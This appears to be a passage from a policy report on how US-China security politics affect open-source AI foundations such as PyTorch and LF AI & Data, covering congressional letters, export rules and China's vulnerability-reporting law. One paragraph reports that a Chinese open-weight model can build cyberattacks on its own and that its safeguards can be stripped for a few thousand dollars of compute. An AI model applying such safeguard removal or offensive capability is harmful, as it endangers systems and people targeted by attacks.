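Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has come closest to challenging these arrangements. On 30 September 2025 he wrote to the head of BIS, mainly about RISC-V, an open design for the basic instructions that a chip executes. In the letter (Office of Senator Warner, 2025), he objected that Chinese companies held nearly half the seats on the board of the organisation behind RISC-V. Two of them, Huawei and Phytium, were on the Entity List. He was also concerned that the organisation had moved to Switzerland.

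Warner then named the PyTorch Foundation and two other industry groups as having accepted leading Chinese companies as members and, in some cases, given them governance roles. He asked BIS to look more closely at such groups, identify them across important technologies and advise American companies on whether to take part. He also suggested that BIS consider using its "deemed export" power when American companies contribute to projects in which listed Chinese companies have governance roles. Under that power, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country.

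Under current law, this power wouldn't cover most of PyTorch, because a deemed export has to involve something the regulations cover, and they exclude published code. Warner accepted that BIS had historically read its rules this way. His request for official advice could do more harm to the foundations, because BIS could issue that advice without changing the exclusion. If BIS merely warned companies about projects that Huawei helps to govern, some corporate lawyers would tell their engineers to avoid them.

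The PyTorch Foundation admitted three more Chinese companies within a year of the letter. BIS doesn't appear to have acted on Warner's proposals.

No lawmaker seems to have singled out LF AI & Data, even though Chinese companies have more formal power there. The most likely reason is that its work matters less to the American economy than PyTorch does. This makes it hard to use the foundation as a low-profile channel for safety work, because if it wrote a safety test that every major laboratory used, someone in Congress would soon ask who had taken part.

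The newest congressional document is a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 20 November 2026. It covers American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

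The chairmen's best argument is about dangerous capabilities. An American developer had reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download Zhipu's weights, and the chairmen said that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Zhipu is on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans send to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

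None of the report's five findings is about open-source foundations. Its recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). If American companies stopped using Qwen, they would have less reason to work with Alibaba's engineers on software that runs it. The report also recommends an "AI bill of materials" listing what a system contains. The Trusted AI Committee of LF AI & Data, the kind of group Warner distrusts, was planning a similar documentation format in 2023, so Congress could end up wanting something that such a group produces.

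Four days before the House report, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule is presumably aimed at companies that rent large amounts of computing power. But shared projects also run contributors' code on cloud machines to test it, so the foundations may want to check that a Huawei engineer's test run doesn't count as remote access.

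### China's rule on reporting software flaws

Chinese law also affects these private exchanges. In July 2021 three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued rules on security flaws in network products, a term that covers software. The rules took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the ministry within two days. The rules encourage others who find flaws to report them too, and forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker.

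The first famous case came within weeks, when Chen Zhaojun, an engineer on Alibaba Cloud's security team, privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j on 24 November 2021. Apache is an American non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and Log4j is a component that programs use to record their activity. The flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, let an attacker take over a vulnerable server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Companies all over the world used Log4j, often without knowing it.

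Security researchers in any country would have expected Chen to tell Apache, and the new rules allowed him to because Apache made the product. But the ministry said it learned of the flaw only on 9 December, fifteen days after he did so, and from someone else. For six months, it suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

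The penalty was light, and it was for failing to inform the ministry, not for informing Apache. Such reports continued, including a later one by Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba Cloud about the flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader. But Chinese companies learned that they should also tell the ministry when they report a serious flaw to a foreign foundation.

This complicates early warnings. Suppose PyTorch's maintainers tell Huawei about a flaw two weeks before they publish the fix. If Huawei ships PyTorch in its own products, it would probably have to tell the ministry within two days. The Chinese government could then know about the flaw for up to twelve days before most users could fix it. American critics fear that Chinese intelligence services would use that time to attack. Maintainers therefore have a reason to leave Chinese companies off early-warning lists even if US law allows them on, but leaving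 them off would expose those companies' customers to attack for longer.

The rules were written for security flaws, and it isn't clear how far they cover a model that gives dangerous advice. An American laboratory would still have to assume that the Chinese government could see a secret test it gave Alibaba. Alibaba could reasonably make a similar assumption about the American government if it shared a test with a Pentagon contractor.

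Beijing might also restrict openness. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cited reports that the Chinese government had considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. An order from Beijing to keep engineers at home would threaten the foundations as much as action by Washington, which most discussion treats as the main threat.

### The critics' case and the foundations' reply

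The security critics' two main complaints are about who benefits and about dependence. On the first, Warner argued that American companies had built shared technology to avoid depending on one another, and in doing so had helped Chinese companies catch up and get around export controls. On the second, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, told Smalley that China uses state money to eliminate competition, and that companies ignore security when a product is cheap enough.

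The Linux Foundation replies that the software is public anyway, which is a strong answer about code. Huawei would still have access to PyTorch if it were removed from the board, but the foundation would lose Huawei's money and some of its engineers' work. Warner's letter also gives no example of a Chinese director who changed a technical decision or slipped something harmful into a project, and the PyTorch charter would make it hard for a director to do either.

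The reply is weaker on what members learn in private. Over years of closed board meetings, each company learns how the others work and what they plan. Whether that worries someone depends on whether they think the chance to talk to a rival is worth giving it insight into PyTorch's budget. The Linux Foundation has a financial interest in saying it is, while a senator who wants to look firm on China has a political interest in saying it isn't.

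One compromise would let companies on the Entity List contribute code and attend open meetings, but not hold board seats. Warner objected mainly to governance roles, and he accepted that some Chinese participation may be unavoidable. A ban on directors from Entity List companies might satisfy the PyTorch charter's requirement of equal treatment, since it would apply to every member. Huawei and Cambricon would lose their directors, while Alibaba would keep its own for now. Safety work in the open groups could continue much as before if Huawei still thought it worthwhile to send people.
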